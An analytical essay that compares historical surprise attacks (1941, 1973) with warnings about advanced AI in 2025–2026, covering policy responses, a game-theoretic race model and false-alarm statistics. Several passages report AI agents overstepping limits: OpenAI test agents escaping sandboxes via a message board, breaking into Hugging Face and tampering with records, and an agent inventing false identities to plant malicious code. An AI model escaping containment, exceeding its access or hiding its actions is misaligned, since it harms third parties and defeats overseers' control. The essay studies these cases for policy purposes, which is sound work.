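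DeepSeek also fits Betts's rule poorly. The question was technical, but the evidence was public, so the problem wasn't a failure to collect it. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a failure of imagination as well as the poor contact between officials and researchers. American export controls had cut China's access to the most advanced chips, and outside observers assumed that progress depended on those chips. But Chinese engineers tailored their software to the hardware they had, a technique that had been known for decades. The observers' mistake looks much more like the Israeli belief that Egypt would not attack without new aircraft than like a failure to collect evidence. It is only one case, however, and a company that publishes its work is much easier to follow than a secret military programme.

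Once a rival has the capability, a government must again judge its political intentions. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that in the Cuban missile crisis, Washington already knew the Soviet missiles existed and was surprised that the Soviet Union dared to send them to Cuba. A government could likewise know exactly what a rival's AI can do and still misjudge whether the rival would use it.

A safety warning depends even less on anyone's political choice, since a system can be dangerous without a foreign leader deciding anything. A government can collect evidence by testing the system and getting records from its maker, which it can require by law if the company is at home. According to Chan and colleagues, such records might settle whether progress would accelerate or fade once AI does all the research. They use a quantity called *r*, which compares the growth of AI's research workforce with the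 growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Progress would accelerate if *r* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the data are limited, and research might also stall for lack of computing power to run experiments. Better estimates require figures that only the companies have, on how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

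### Would an abrupt advance be a fundamental surprise?

In Zvi Lanir's terms, whether a surprise is situational or fundamental depends on how the victim sees the world, so the same event can be situational for some people and fundamental for others. If China released a somewhat better model a few months earlier than expected, the surprise would be situational, because American officials already think of China as a competitor. DeepSeek came closer to a fundamental surprise because it overturned an assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Langan Riekhof and Lin put it in the same category as Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, which shocked Americans because a country they thought backward had reached orbit first. A decisive Chinese lead would be a fundamental surprise for the United States, because it would contradict the country's idea of its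 own strength.

An intelligence explosion would be a fundamental surprise for most governments, whose plans assume that AI will improve at roughly the pace of recent years and that people will direct the research. For many AI researchers it would be a situational surprise, because computer scientists have long discussed the possibility and would mainly be wrong about the timing. The people with the authority to respond are therefore likely to find the warning harder to believe than those giving it do.

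One national security expert told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap". That is close to Betts's view of surprise attack, but it is weaker support than it sounds, because the remark comes from a passage on why officials need direct experience of using AI, not one on warnings they ignored. The interviewers also work for a company that sells AI.

Lanir thought that the mistaken picture behind a fundamental surprise builds up gradually, so people should look for it long before the event. Shapira accordingly wants Israeli intelligence officers and commanders to list the assumptions behind their plans and check them together. A similar list for AI might include that a new model takes months to train, or that a company's staff can tell what its systems are doing.

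Israel's experience suggests that even this may not be enough. Shapira notes that military intelligence and Shin Bet warned in 2023 that Israel looked weak, but do not seem to have applied this to Gaza. Amit Sa'ar, who wrote some of those warnings, expected an attack from the north. Officials can accept a general warning without questioning the assumption they rely on most.

### What carries over

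Acting on a warning about AI has serious drawbacks, as mobilising reservists did for Israel. If a government restrains its companies because of a safety warning, it may lose ground to a rival and delay medical advances. Speeding up because of a warning about a rival may make its own systems less safe and frighten the other side. Chan and colleagues note that the prospect of a decisive lead could even give rivals a reason to strike first.

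The evidence is also ambiguous, and may remain so until very late. To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the research AI performs and how quickly its algorithms improve. But both figures would rise whether an explosion or a bottleneck lay ahead, just as Syria's build-up could have meant that it planned to attack or that it feared being attacked. Waiting for clarity could use up the time available to act. In a US Defense Department model that Proctor describes, the time left for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous. Copple watched officers struggle to define "unambiguous warning", and they would probably find it no easier to define for AI.

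Officials can also take comfort in expecting AI progress to continue as it has. Progress has been fast but largely steady, so this expectation has worked well, as the Israeli conception did until 1973. Systems with remarkable abilities still fail at some tasks that people can do, which makes it easy to dismiss warnings. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

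### What does not carry over

An army that plans to attack eventually picks a day, and a well-placed agent such as Ashraf Marwan can report it. Nobody has picked a day for an AI disaster, so an agent has no date to report. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, but these are estimates of a trend, which stolen plans can't confirm. Many warnings about AI also look further ahead than intelligence services normally do. Proctor reports that the scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon put the range of strategic warning at six months to two years.

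Deception matters for warnings about a rival's AI, since a state may hide or exaggerate its progress. Safety warnings usually involve no enemy trying to mislead anyone, so a pandemic is a better comparison than an invasion. Ikani includes COVID-19 among her cases partly to show how a warning system handles a non-military threat, with many people outside the intelligence services involved. Leaders can neglect a sound warning even when nobody is deceiving them. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that governments had received numerous warnings of a pandemic, but that leaders were busy with current events and thought one unlikely.

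Advanced AI may not stay like a virus in this respect. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on cyber security tests, co-ordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. If a system may alter the evidence about itself, its testers have to ask what it would do when nobody is watching, which is closer to judging an enemy's intentions than to measuring a machine.

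Private companies own the evidence about their AI systems, a situation with no real equivalent in 1941. The nearest parallel is from 1973, when Eli Zeira controlled the listening devices in Cairo and Israel's leaders had to rely on his word, although he had already made up his mind. A company likewise knows more than the government about its own systems and has an interest in how the government sees them. Unlike Golda Meir, though, a government that doubts a company can send in its own testers, if it has the legal power and people who know what to look for.

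AI danger also tends to grow in steps, whereas an invasion begins on a particular day. A system may become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it surpasses people at everything, which would give governments time to respond. Gradual growth also makes possible a warning shot, a limited AI incident that could alert people to a larger danger before it arrives. The Hugging Face break-in may have been one. But small steps can also lull people, as Egypt's yearly exercises lulled Israeli analysts. Officials who have seen several alarming but harmless AI releases may treat the next one as routine. An intelligence explosion would remove much of the advantage of gradual growth because the steps would follow each other quickly.

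Most warnings of attack travelled in secret to a few readers, while many warnings about AI are public. Chan's colleagues on the paper include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's pioneers. A secretive chief like Filipp Golikov, who doctored reports for Stalin, would find it hard to suppress a public warning. But ministers can also read experts who disagree. *On Warning* observes that an intelligence officer who warns of everything is technically safe from the charge of failing to warn. A large number of independent warners can have much the same effect on a minister as that officer, even if none of them intends it.

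### The Hoover framework

Langan Riekhof and Lin, writing for Stanford's Hoover Institution, extend the idea of strategic surprise to technology. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, changes an important field and requires a major response. They start from four traditional kinds of strategic surprise: attacks, new capabilities, new uses of existing weapons, and unexpected behaviour. DeepSeek falls under unexpected behaviour, along with Sputnik and the Arab uprisings of 2011.

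They add six kinds of surprise that can occur during the life of a technology. A scientific breakthrough may be a surprise in itself, or it may arrive at an unexpected time, as the Soviet bomb did. People may find new uses for a technology or adopt it unexpectedly fast. The technology may have consequences that appear only much later, or it may combine with other changes to produce unforeseen effects.

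Warnings about rivals fit easily into this scheme, mostly as surprises of timing. Warnings about safety fit less well. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that a technology can cause strategic disruption without anyone intending it, but none of their six kinds describes a system that acts against its operators. The closest is probably the late consequence, and their examples of it are asbestos and plastic. Both took decades to cause alarm, and neither could tamper with the evidence, as an AI system might.

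They recommend improving foresight by scanning published research widely, questioning assumptions, running scenarios and asking scientists to work through a competitor's problems under the competitor's constraints. To make governments more resilient, they recommend expert teams, rehearsed responses, plans for informing the public, and rules agreed before a technology matures. They also want people who review past surprises to ask why leaders had no contingency plan, because blaming a failure of warning lets policymakers avoid responsibility for their own inaction.

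Betts's objection that similar reforms have often disappointed applies to the proposals for foresight. These proposals also assume that published papers and patents will give ample early warning, which worked for DeepSeek but would miss research that companies keep to themselves. Most of the proposals for resilience depend less on correct predictions and are closer to Roberta Wohlstetter's advice. One exception is a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers, which resembles the Israeli unit that failed to prevent the surprise of 2023.

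### Using the history fairly

The cases of 1941 and 1973 are good evidence about how a government may misjudge what a rival will do with a powerful AI system, but they are poor evidence against spending more to find out whether the rival has one. Midway is a fairer precedent for that question, because Admiral Nimitz learned something from reading part of the Japanese naval code that he could not have learned by being more open-minded. The DeepSeek case is a reason to spend some of the money on people who can explain public research to officials.

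The history of surprise attacks is useful for AI safety warnings mainly because of what it shows about organisations and incentives. Leaders question warnings that demand a sacrifice more closely than they question reassurance, as Benjamin Netanyahu seems to have done in 2023, and subordinates keep quiet when speaking up is risky. Both could happen in a company as easily as in an army. The unbroken run of successful surprises that Azar Gat describes is much less relevant, because it depends on attackers who choose their moment. It would become more relevant if AI systems learned to behave well until nobody could stop them.

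The history of ignored warnings does not by itself make a new warning more credible, whether it concerns an attack or AI. Historians remember Richard Sorge's reports to Stalin because Germany did invade. An official who dismisses a warning about AI may be repeating Stalin's mistake, but the only way to find out is to examine the evidence for that warning.

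## How governments received warnings about AI in 2025 and 2026

Between March 2025 and September 2026, governments received at least six prominent warnings about advanced AI. The warnings came from analysts, intelligence agencies, companies and a departing researcher, and went mostly to the US government because the leading AI companies are American. Nobody can yet say whether all six were right, so they are weaker evidence than the cases of 1941 and 1973 that leaders ignore sound warnings. They are better evidence in one respect, because accounts of them have not yet been shaped by hindsight after a catastrophe.

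### Two general warnings

Jim Mitre of RAND gave a Senate subcommittee strategic warning on 25 March 2025. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of human ones. He noted that the government was not developing the technology, and urged officials to learn what the technology could do and to plan for a loss of control. A year later a company announced a model with alarming programming abilities. President Trump then ordered agencies to devise a test for dangerous cyber abilities and a procedure for examining models before release, so neither seems to have been ready. Any plans for a loss of control may be secret.

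The second warning was the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, which called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment gave AI much more prominence than those of 2024 and 2025 had. The agencies treated AI mainly as something that strengthens other threats, from China to terrorist groups, rather than as a threat in its own right. That is probably accurate, but it gives no particular official anything to do. The agencies also stressed staying ahead in AI, which was already the administration's policy, so accepting the warning required no change.

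The 2026 assessment contained almost nothing about election interference or disinformation, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. Between the two, the administration and its party had dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation. The agencies may have judged other dangers more pressing. They may also have left out something their leaders did not want to read, a much milder form of what Filipp Golikov did for Stalin.

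### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In tests the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Instead, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their software before similar models became common. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). At that point 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched.

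On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the scheme, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risk and protect their systems. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders the same week, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

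The companies with access also acted. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The warning was unusually easy to act on. A company could check it by running the model on its own software, much as Admiral Nimitz came to trust the Midway forecast by learning how the codebreakers worked. Repairing a flaw also threatens no one's interests except those of attackers.

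Ovais Rehman Shah, a law student, points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, that the bank meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The country's two most senior financial officials had warned the bankers without telling them what they had to do about it. Shah proposes that regulators decide in advance which conditions call for such a meeting, circulate a written summary afterwards and require each bank to pass it to the board committee that oversees risk. Without those steps, a warning could easily go no further than the chief executive.

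### From warning to executive order

It took two months to turn the alarm over Mythos into policy. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government new models before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the order to concern about models like Mythos. Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

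The night before, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had lobbied against the draft. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that companies could give the government access for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

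The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough in cyber attack to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government early access. Another clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or permit. The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. On 3 August the administration said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose its contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July.

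The administration was much tougher when it had a specific reason. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that avoided licensing, officials told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026), Anthropic said officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which would have made it as dangerous as Mythos 5. The models became available again several weeks later.

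This episode fits Erik Dahl's theory that leaders act on precise warnings. Officials knew of a particular weakness in a named model, and they acted at some commercial cost. Five Democratic senators complained about that cost in August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, they wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under American trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the suspension. They argued that customers who fear losing access overnight may turn to Chinese models. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, the same senators criticised the government for not explaining how it judged a model's risk to national security.

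### The intelligence agencies' statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would soon overwhelm many defences. They wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Officials are usually the ones who refuse to believe a warning, but here they were giving one, mainly to company boards and executives, whom they told to make sure that their defences would hold up in a real incident.

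The agencies' statement was a general appeal that imposed no obligations, so it is hard to tell whether anyone changed anything because of it. The agencies were right about the capability and, if anything, expected it too late. When they published the statement, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had been reaching the internet without permission for nearly four weeks. Less than three weeks later, those agents broke into another company. However, the agencies had malicious attackers in mind, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack anybody.

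### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best documented of the six cases, because OpenAI published a detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its warning signs were also the clearest of the six and spread the least.

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model when it completes a task. Each agent worked in an isolated virtual computer, in many cases without internet access or any permitted way to contact other agents, but agents could install software from a package store inside OpenAI. On 12 May an agent left a note in that store asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May another agent reached the internet by getting the store to send a request on its behalf. Agents were soon using the store as a message board to share methods of getting out.

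A team inside OpenAI noticed some of the messages and internet use in late May. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the store and it stopped working. The security team blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, and the company resumed its tests. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, so they did not remove the cause.

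By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board. They were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and no OpenAI model had yet solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones discussed on the board. Agents that could not find an answer began to look elsewhere. On 10 July one of them shared 14 Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and the next day agents used previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

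Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI went public on 21 July in its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), which did not mention what the internal team had seen in May. The officials and members of Congress who reacted in July therefore had an incomplete account.

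The agents left plenty of traces. They wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and one noted that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had software that reads such reasoning and flags trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, since the staff had by then learned what to look for. Even so, the case resembles October 1973, when Israel's best listening system was switched off.

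In this case, the failures were in collecting information and communicating it inside a private company. The signs from May never reached the leaders who needed them, so disbelief was not the problem. Even a government agency with excellent analysts would not have learned of the signs any sooner unless OpenAI had been required to report them or someone had been allowed to look for them.

### What followed the break-in

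Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and members of Congress had proposed legislation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that was taking dangerous actions its developer had not intended. Six members of Congress from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. Before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner had suggested requiring companies to submit such models to the NSA for testing.

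Others sought information. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and an explanation of why it had failed to detect the activity as it happened. An oversight letter published by Representative Casar's office listed related incidents. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed on 4 August that agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice used real outside accounts or services during the institute's tests, without authorisation or any need to do so. The same model had also taken part in the Hugging Face break-in.

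Trump said on 29 July that he was "looking at controls" but did not want the kind under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China". He added that AI was "bigger than the internet ever was" and that he did not want to restrict the people building it. *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports these remarks, and also reports that OpenAI had said in June it would restrict the release of a new model at the administration's request.

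OpenAI responded more strongly than the government did. It locked away the research model most responsible for the break-in and delayed its most advanced training. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. To fix the failure of communication, it said it was setting clearer rules on when staff must pass a concern up, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. It now requires the software that reads models' reasoning to run on all training and tests in which its strongest models use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is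 false, so the work should stop even if nobody is sure of the danger. By late August some research was slowly resuming under the new controls.

### The public warning of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for three years, resigned and wrote posts accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw the posts, according to Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon said companies were racing to build self-improving systems without adequate safety measures. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon told Axios (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to leave.

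Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Companies usually dispute what a departing critic says about them, but this warning reached a vast audience with support from inside the company. Sceptics who think AI firms exaggerate the danger of their own products would discount Hubinger's agreement as well.

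The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) links the episode to calls from industry leaders for a coordinated slowdown and to bills that would suspend AI progress until the federal government could oversee it. These bills go much further than the July proposals, which would let companies keep developing models while auditors or officials checked them.

### Disbelief or cost

Leaders may fail to act on a warning because they doubt it, or because they accept it but think the response has too many drawbacks. Sacks's reported remark about "doomers" clearly expressed doubt. Trump objected to the drawbacks in May and July, saying both times that restrictions might lose the United States its lead over China.

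President Trump called AI bigger than the internet, so he evidently believed it was powerful, but it is much less clear that he believed it could escape human control. Someone who believes only that AI is powerful has a strong reason to build it faster, whereas fear of losing control is a reason for caution. The response to Mythos suggests that officials readily believed in the danger of hackers using AI. They responded to the Hugging Face incident mostly by monitoring it and talking about controls.

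Janice Gross Stein's account of Israel in 2023 predicts that leaders will resist warnings that demand a sacrifice from them. Much of the American record fits this prediction. The threat assessment of March 2026 called for nothing new, and the warning about Mythos left most of the work to banks and software companies. The order that Trump delayed in May would have held up the products of companies whose success was central to his policy, and he signed it only once it required less.

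The June 2026 suspension seems to be the exception, because it immediately hurt a leading American company, but the original instruction was to keep foreigners away from the models, which protects a lead over rivals. Anthropic's withdrawal of the models from American customers was a side effect. Officials also reversed the suspension within weeks, whereas a licensing system would be hard to remove.

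The closest historical parallel is probably the period before 11 September 2001 as Jack Davis describes it, when policymakers accepted a general warning but did not take protective measures that matched it. Davis thought they were wrong, but Trump may not be, since losing the lead to China could also be dangerous and nobody has shown how much safety 90 days of review would have added. The public record may also understate what governments did, because the tests under the June order are classified.

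### A weekly council to assemble the signs

Jen Easterly, who headed the US cyber security agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, also compared AI with the months before September 2001, but drew a different lesson. In August 2026 she wrote in the Oman Observer that the information had been available in 2001 but nobody had assembled it into a picture alarming enough to act on. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, described the warning systems as "blinking red". Easterly thinks the leading AI companies are now producing similar warning signs. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, she cites an Anthropic agent that invented false identities while trying to get malicious code into open-source software. Neither did serious harm, which she thinks makes them easy to dismiss.

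Easterly proposes an AI risks council where technical leaders from the companies would meet weekly with senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including intelligence about Chinese systems, and ask "what is the most dangerous plausible story these signals could be telling us". After each meeting, the council would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, gaps in the members' knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this needs no new agency or law, and points to a body she set up at CISA in which competing companies shared information about threats.

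The council would address the problem Roberta Wohlstetter found in the events of 1941, when different offices held different pieces of the evidence. Naming one responsible official also improves on the bank meeting of April 2026, after which nobody had to do anything. But the proposal depends on companies knowing what has happened in their own systems. In June 2026 OpenAI's representative could not have told the council about the message board unless the team that saw it had passed the news up. A council might encourage such reports by giving staff somewhere to send them, but it would not have made OpenAI switch on its monitoring.

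Easterly's other examples are the Challenger space shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. These are all disasters, so they cannot show how often similar warnings are not followed by one. She concedes that not every warning deserves drastic action. But a council that asks every week for the most dangerous plausible story will always get one, and the White House official would soon have to decide which to ignore.

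The council would help least if the main obstacle is the downsides of acting on a warning. The president already knew about Mythos when he postponed the order in May, and about the break-in when he said he did not want to restrict the industry. Better-organized information might have changed his mind, or he might still have worried about China.

### Why a warning shot might not slow a race

A mathematical argument suggests that worrying about a rival could outweigh almost any warning. The finance researcher David Tan first circulated it in December 2025 and revised it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026). In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The winner pays I in investment and takes a prize worth V. The system is safe with probability p, which rises with the time spent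 on safety research. If it is unsafe, there is a catastrophe and each player loses D, including the one who held back.

If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

- for the player who deploys first, p × V − (1 − p) × D − I
- for the player who holds back, −(1 − p) × D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever p × V is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

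In an example with invented numbers, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the prize is worth 20, the investment is 10 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each player. The first to deploy can expect to lose 14, and a player who lets the rival go first can expect to lose 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each prefers to go first. If a limited disaster then persuades everyone that the loss from a catastrophe would be 200, the expected losses become 34 and 40. The advantage of going first is still 6, so neither player slows down. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the loss from a catastrophe grows.

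The result is worse if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If the rival's chance of success is only 60 per cent, the advantage of going first is 26 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and 46 when the loss is 200. A warning shot then speeds up the race, because it makes each side more anxious to stop a rival it considers careless from winning. Trump's remark that China "has virtually no controls" could support this reasoning, though his main worry was losing.

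In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from an AI race because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. War therefore harms only the state that starts it, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In an AI race, a player who waits can still suffer from the other's mistake.

Tan's conclusion about warning shots assumes an event that makes the catastrophe look bigger. An event could also show that systems are less likely to be safe, which lowers p, and p does not cancel. In the example, if the chance of safety fell from 80 to 40 per cent, going first would be 2 worse than holding back, and a sensible player would wait. The Hugging Face break-in was mostly evidence of this kind, since it showed that a leading company had failed to contain its own agents. But the effect matters less if the prize is huge. With a prize worth 100 instead of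 20, going first would still be better by 30.

The model also assumes that if one player waits, the rival will deploy. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins. They found that if the cost of an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of being first, both sides can settle on cooperating, because neither gains by breaking away while the other holds back. The two results differ on the effect of a larger D mainly because they differ on whether the rival would return restraint. A warning shot could therefore matter a great deal if it let each side believe the other would hold back, for instance by giving both governments a reason to accept inspections.

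OpenAI's pause in August after an alarming event is compatible with Tan's argument, even though the company was in a race, because much of the harm from the event fell on OpenAI alone. It faced angry members of Congress, oversight letters and damage to its reputation. Harm that falls on one player does not cancel out. Tan proposes two remedies based on the same principle. Under the first, a developer must deposit a large sum before deployment and would lose it by releasing a system without an independent safety certificate. The second guarantees the loser a share of the prize, which removes the reason to rush if that share reaches half.

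Tan concedes that a warning shot would work if it were severe enough to bring in measures like these. The July proposal for independent audits includes part of the first measure, Tan's deposit, which would also depend on an outside check of the system. The proposal would give companies under American law less reason to rush, but it would not change a Chinese rival's incentives.

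## How false alarms wear down belief

A leader who acts on a warning and then sees nothing happen may be less willing to act on the next one. Researchers call this fall in belief or response the cry-wolf effect. The best-known military example is Israel's alert in May 1973, which passed without an attack less than five months before the Yom Kippur War.

### The alert of May 1973

Israel's leaders had already been through one alarm that winter, and it did not lead to war. In late 1972 they received reports that President Sadat had ordered the Egyptian army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for a larger operation. Golda Meir called a meeting on 1 December, where Moshe Dayan predicted local shooting along the Suez Canal early in 1973, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*.

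By April, new reports said that Egypt would attack in mid-May. On 24 April Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told Meir and other ministers that the news came from "authorized sources" but that Egypt was unlikely to open fire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. He thought the Arabs knew they were not ready. Dayan and David Elazar, the chief of staff, prepared the army for war anyway, in an alert called Blue-White. Egypt's army then stood down. Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and Dayan and Elazar were reluctant to challenge his analyses afterwards, according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a profile first published in the Times of Israel.

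*Analysis, War, and Decision* reports that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he still lacked influence in October, when he was right. Betts's source was a personal communication from Michael Handel in November 1977, which is weak evidence for such a widely repeated story. But the profile of Zeira supports it, and so does the change in Dayan, who by July was saying that he expected no general war for ten years, according to Chorev's *Surprise Attack: The Case of the Yom-Kippur War* (1996).

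Zeira had opposed the alert, so when it ended without an attack, his standing rose and Elazar's fell. When the two men disagreed in October, Zeira's record looked better than Elazar's.

Zeira's record was partly luck. After the war it emerged that Sadat had meant to attack in May but postponed at the request of his ally, President Assad of Syria. The Soviet Union had promised Assad anti-aircraft missiles and tanks, and his army needed a few months to absorb them. The reports Israel received in the spring were therefore right about Egypt's plan, which changed for reasons unrelated to Israel's alert.

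Roger Merrick, a fairly junior analyst in the US State Department, gave a warning that held up better. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*, he wrote in May that, without a credible American peace initiative, the chance of war within six months was better than even. Because Merrick gave a period rather than a particular day, Sadat's postponement did not make him wrong.

The cost of Blue-White is uncertain. Popular accounts call it expensive, and some give a figure of about 10 million dollars without a clear source. Israel also kept some of what it paid for, including the forward base that helped its reservists reach the Golan in October. Elazar's loss of influence probably mattered more than the money.

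### Why alarms about rare events are mostly false

Even a good alarm will usually be wrong if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in any month (the base rate) is 1 per cent, and that the alarm sounds in 90 per cent of months when an attack is coming and 5 per cent of months when none is. In 1,000 months there will be about ten attacks, and the alarm will sound before nine of them. It will also sound in about 50 of the 990 quiet months. So only nine of the 59 alarms, about 15 per cent, will be right.

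Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. If p is the base rate, h is the chance that the alarm sounds when an attack is coming, and f is the chance that it sounds when none is, then:

probability of attack, given an alarm = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

With the numbers above, that is 0.009 divided by 0.0585, or 15 per cent.

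An alarm that is wrong 85 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on. As with the extra tanks on the Golan, acting makes sense whenever the probability of attack is greater than C ÷ L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If mobilising costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100, the leader should mobilise at any probability above 5 per cent, so a 15 per cent chance that the alarm is right is more than enough. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* reports that Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal, made the same argument to him in 1973, saying that a needless call-up would waste money but failing to make a necessary one would mean disaster.

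People find it hard to accept that frequent false alarms can be worth tolerating. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, applied this reasoning to Aesop's fable and estimated that sensible villagers might have put up with false alarms up to 90 per cent of the time, because a needless run up the hill is a much smaller loss than a flock of sheep. The villagers in the story gave up at about 67 per cent, counting two false cries and one true one.

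Suppose that a run of false alarms convinces the leader that the alarm sounds in 20 per cent of quiet months, up from 5. Bayes' rule then gives 0.009 divided by 0.207, so the same alarm implies only a 4 per cent chance of attack. That is below the 5 per cent needed for action, so the leader ignores the alarm. The enemy and the leader's rule are the same as before, and only the estimate of f has changed. With these numbers, the leader stops acting once that estimate passes about 17 per cent.

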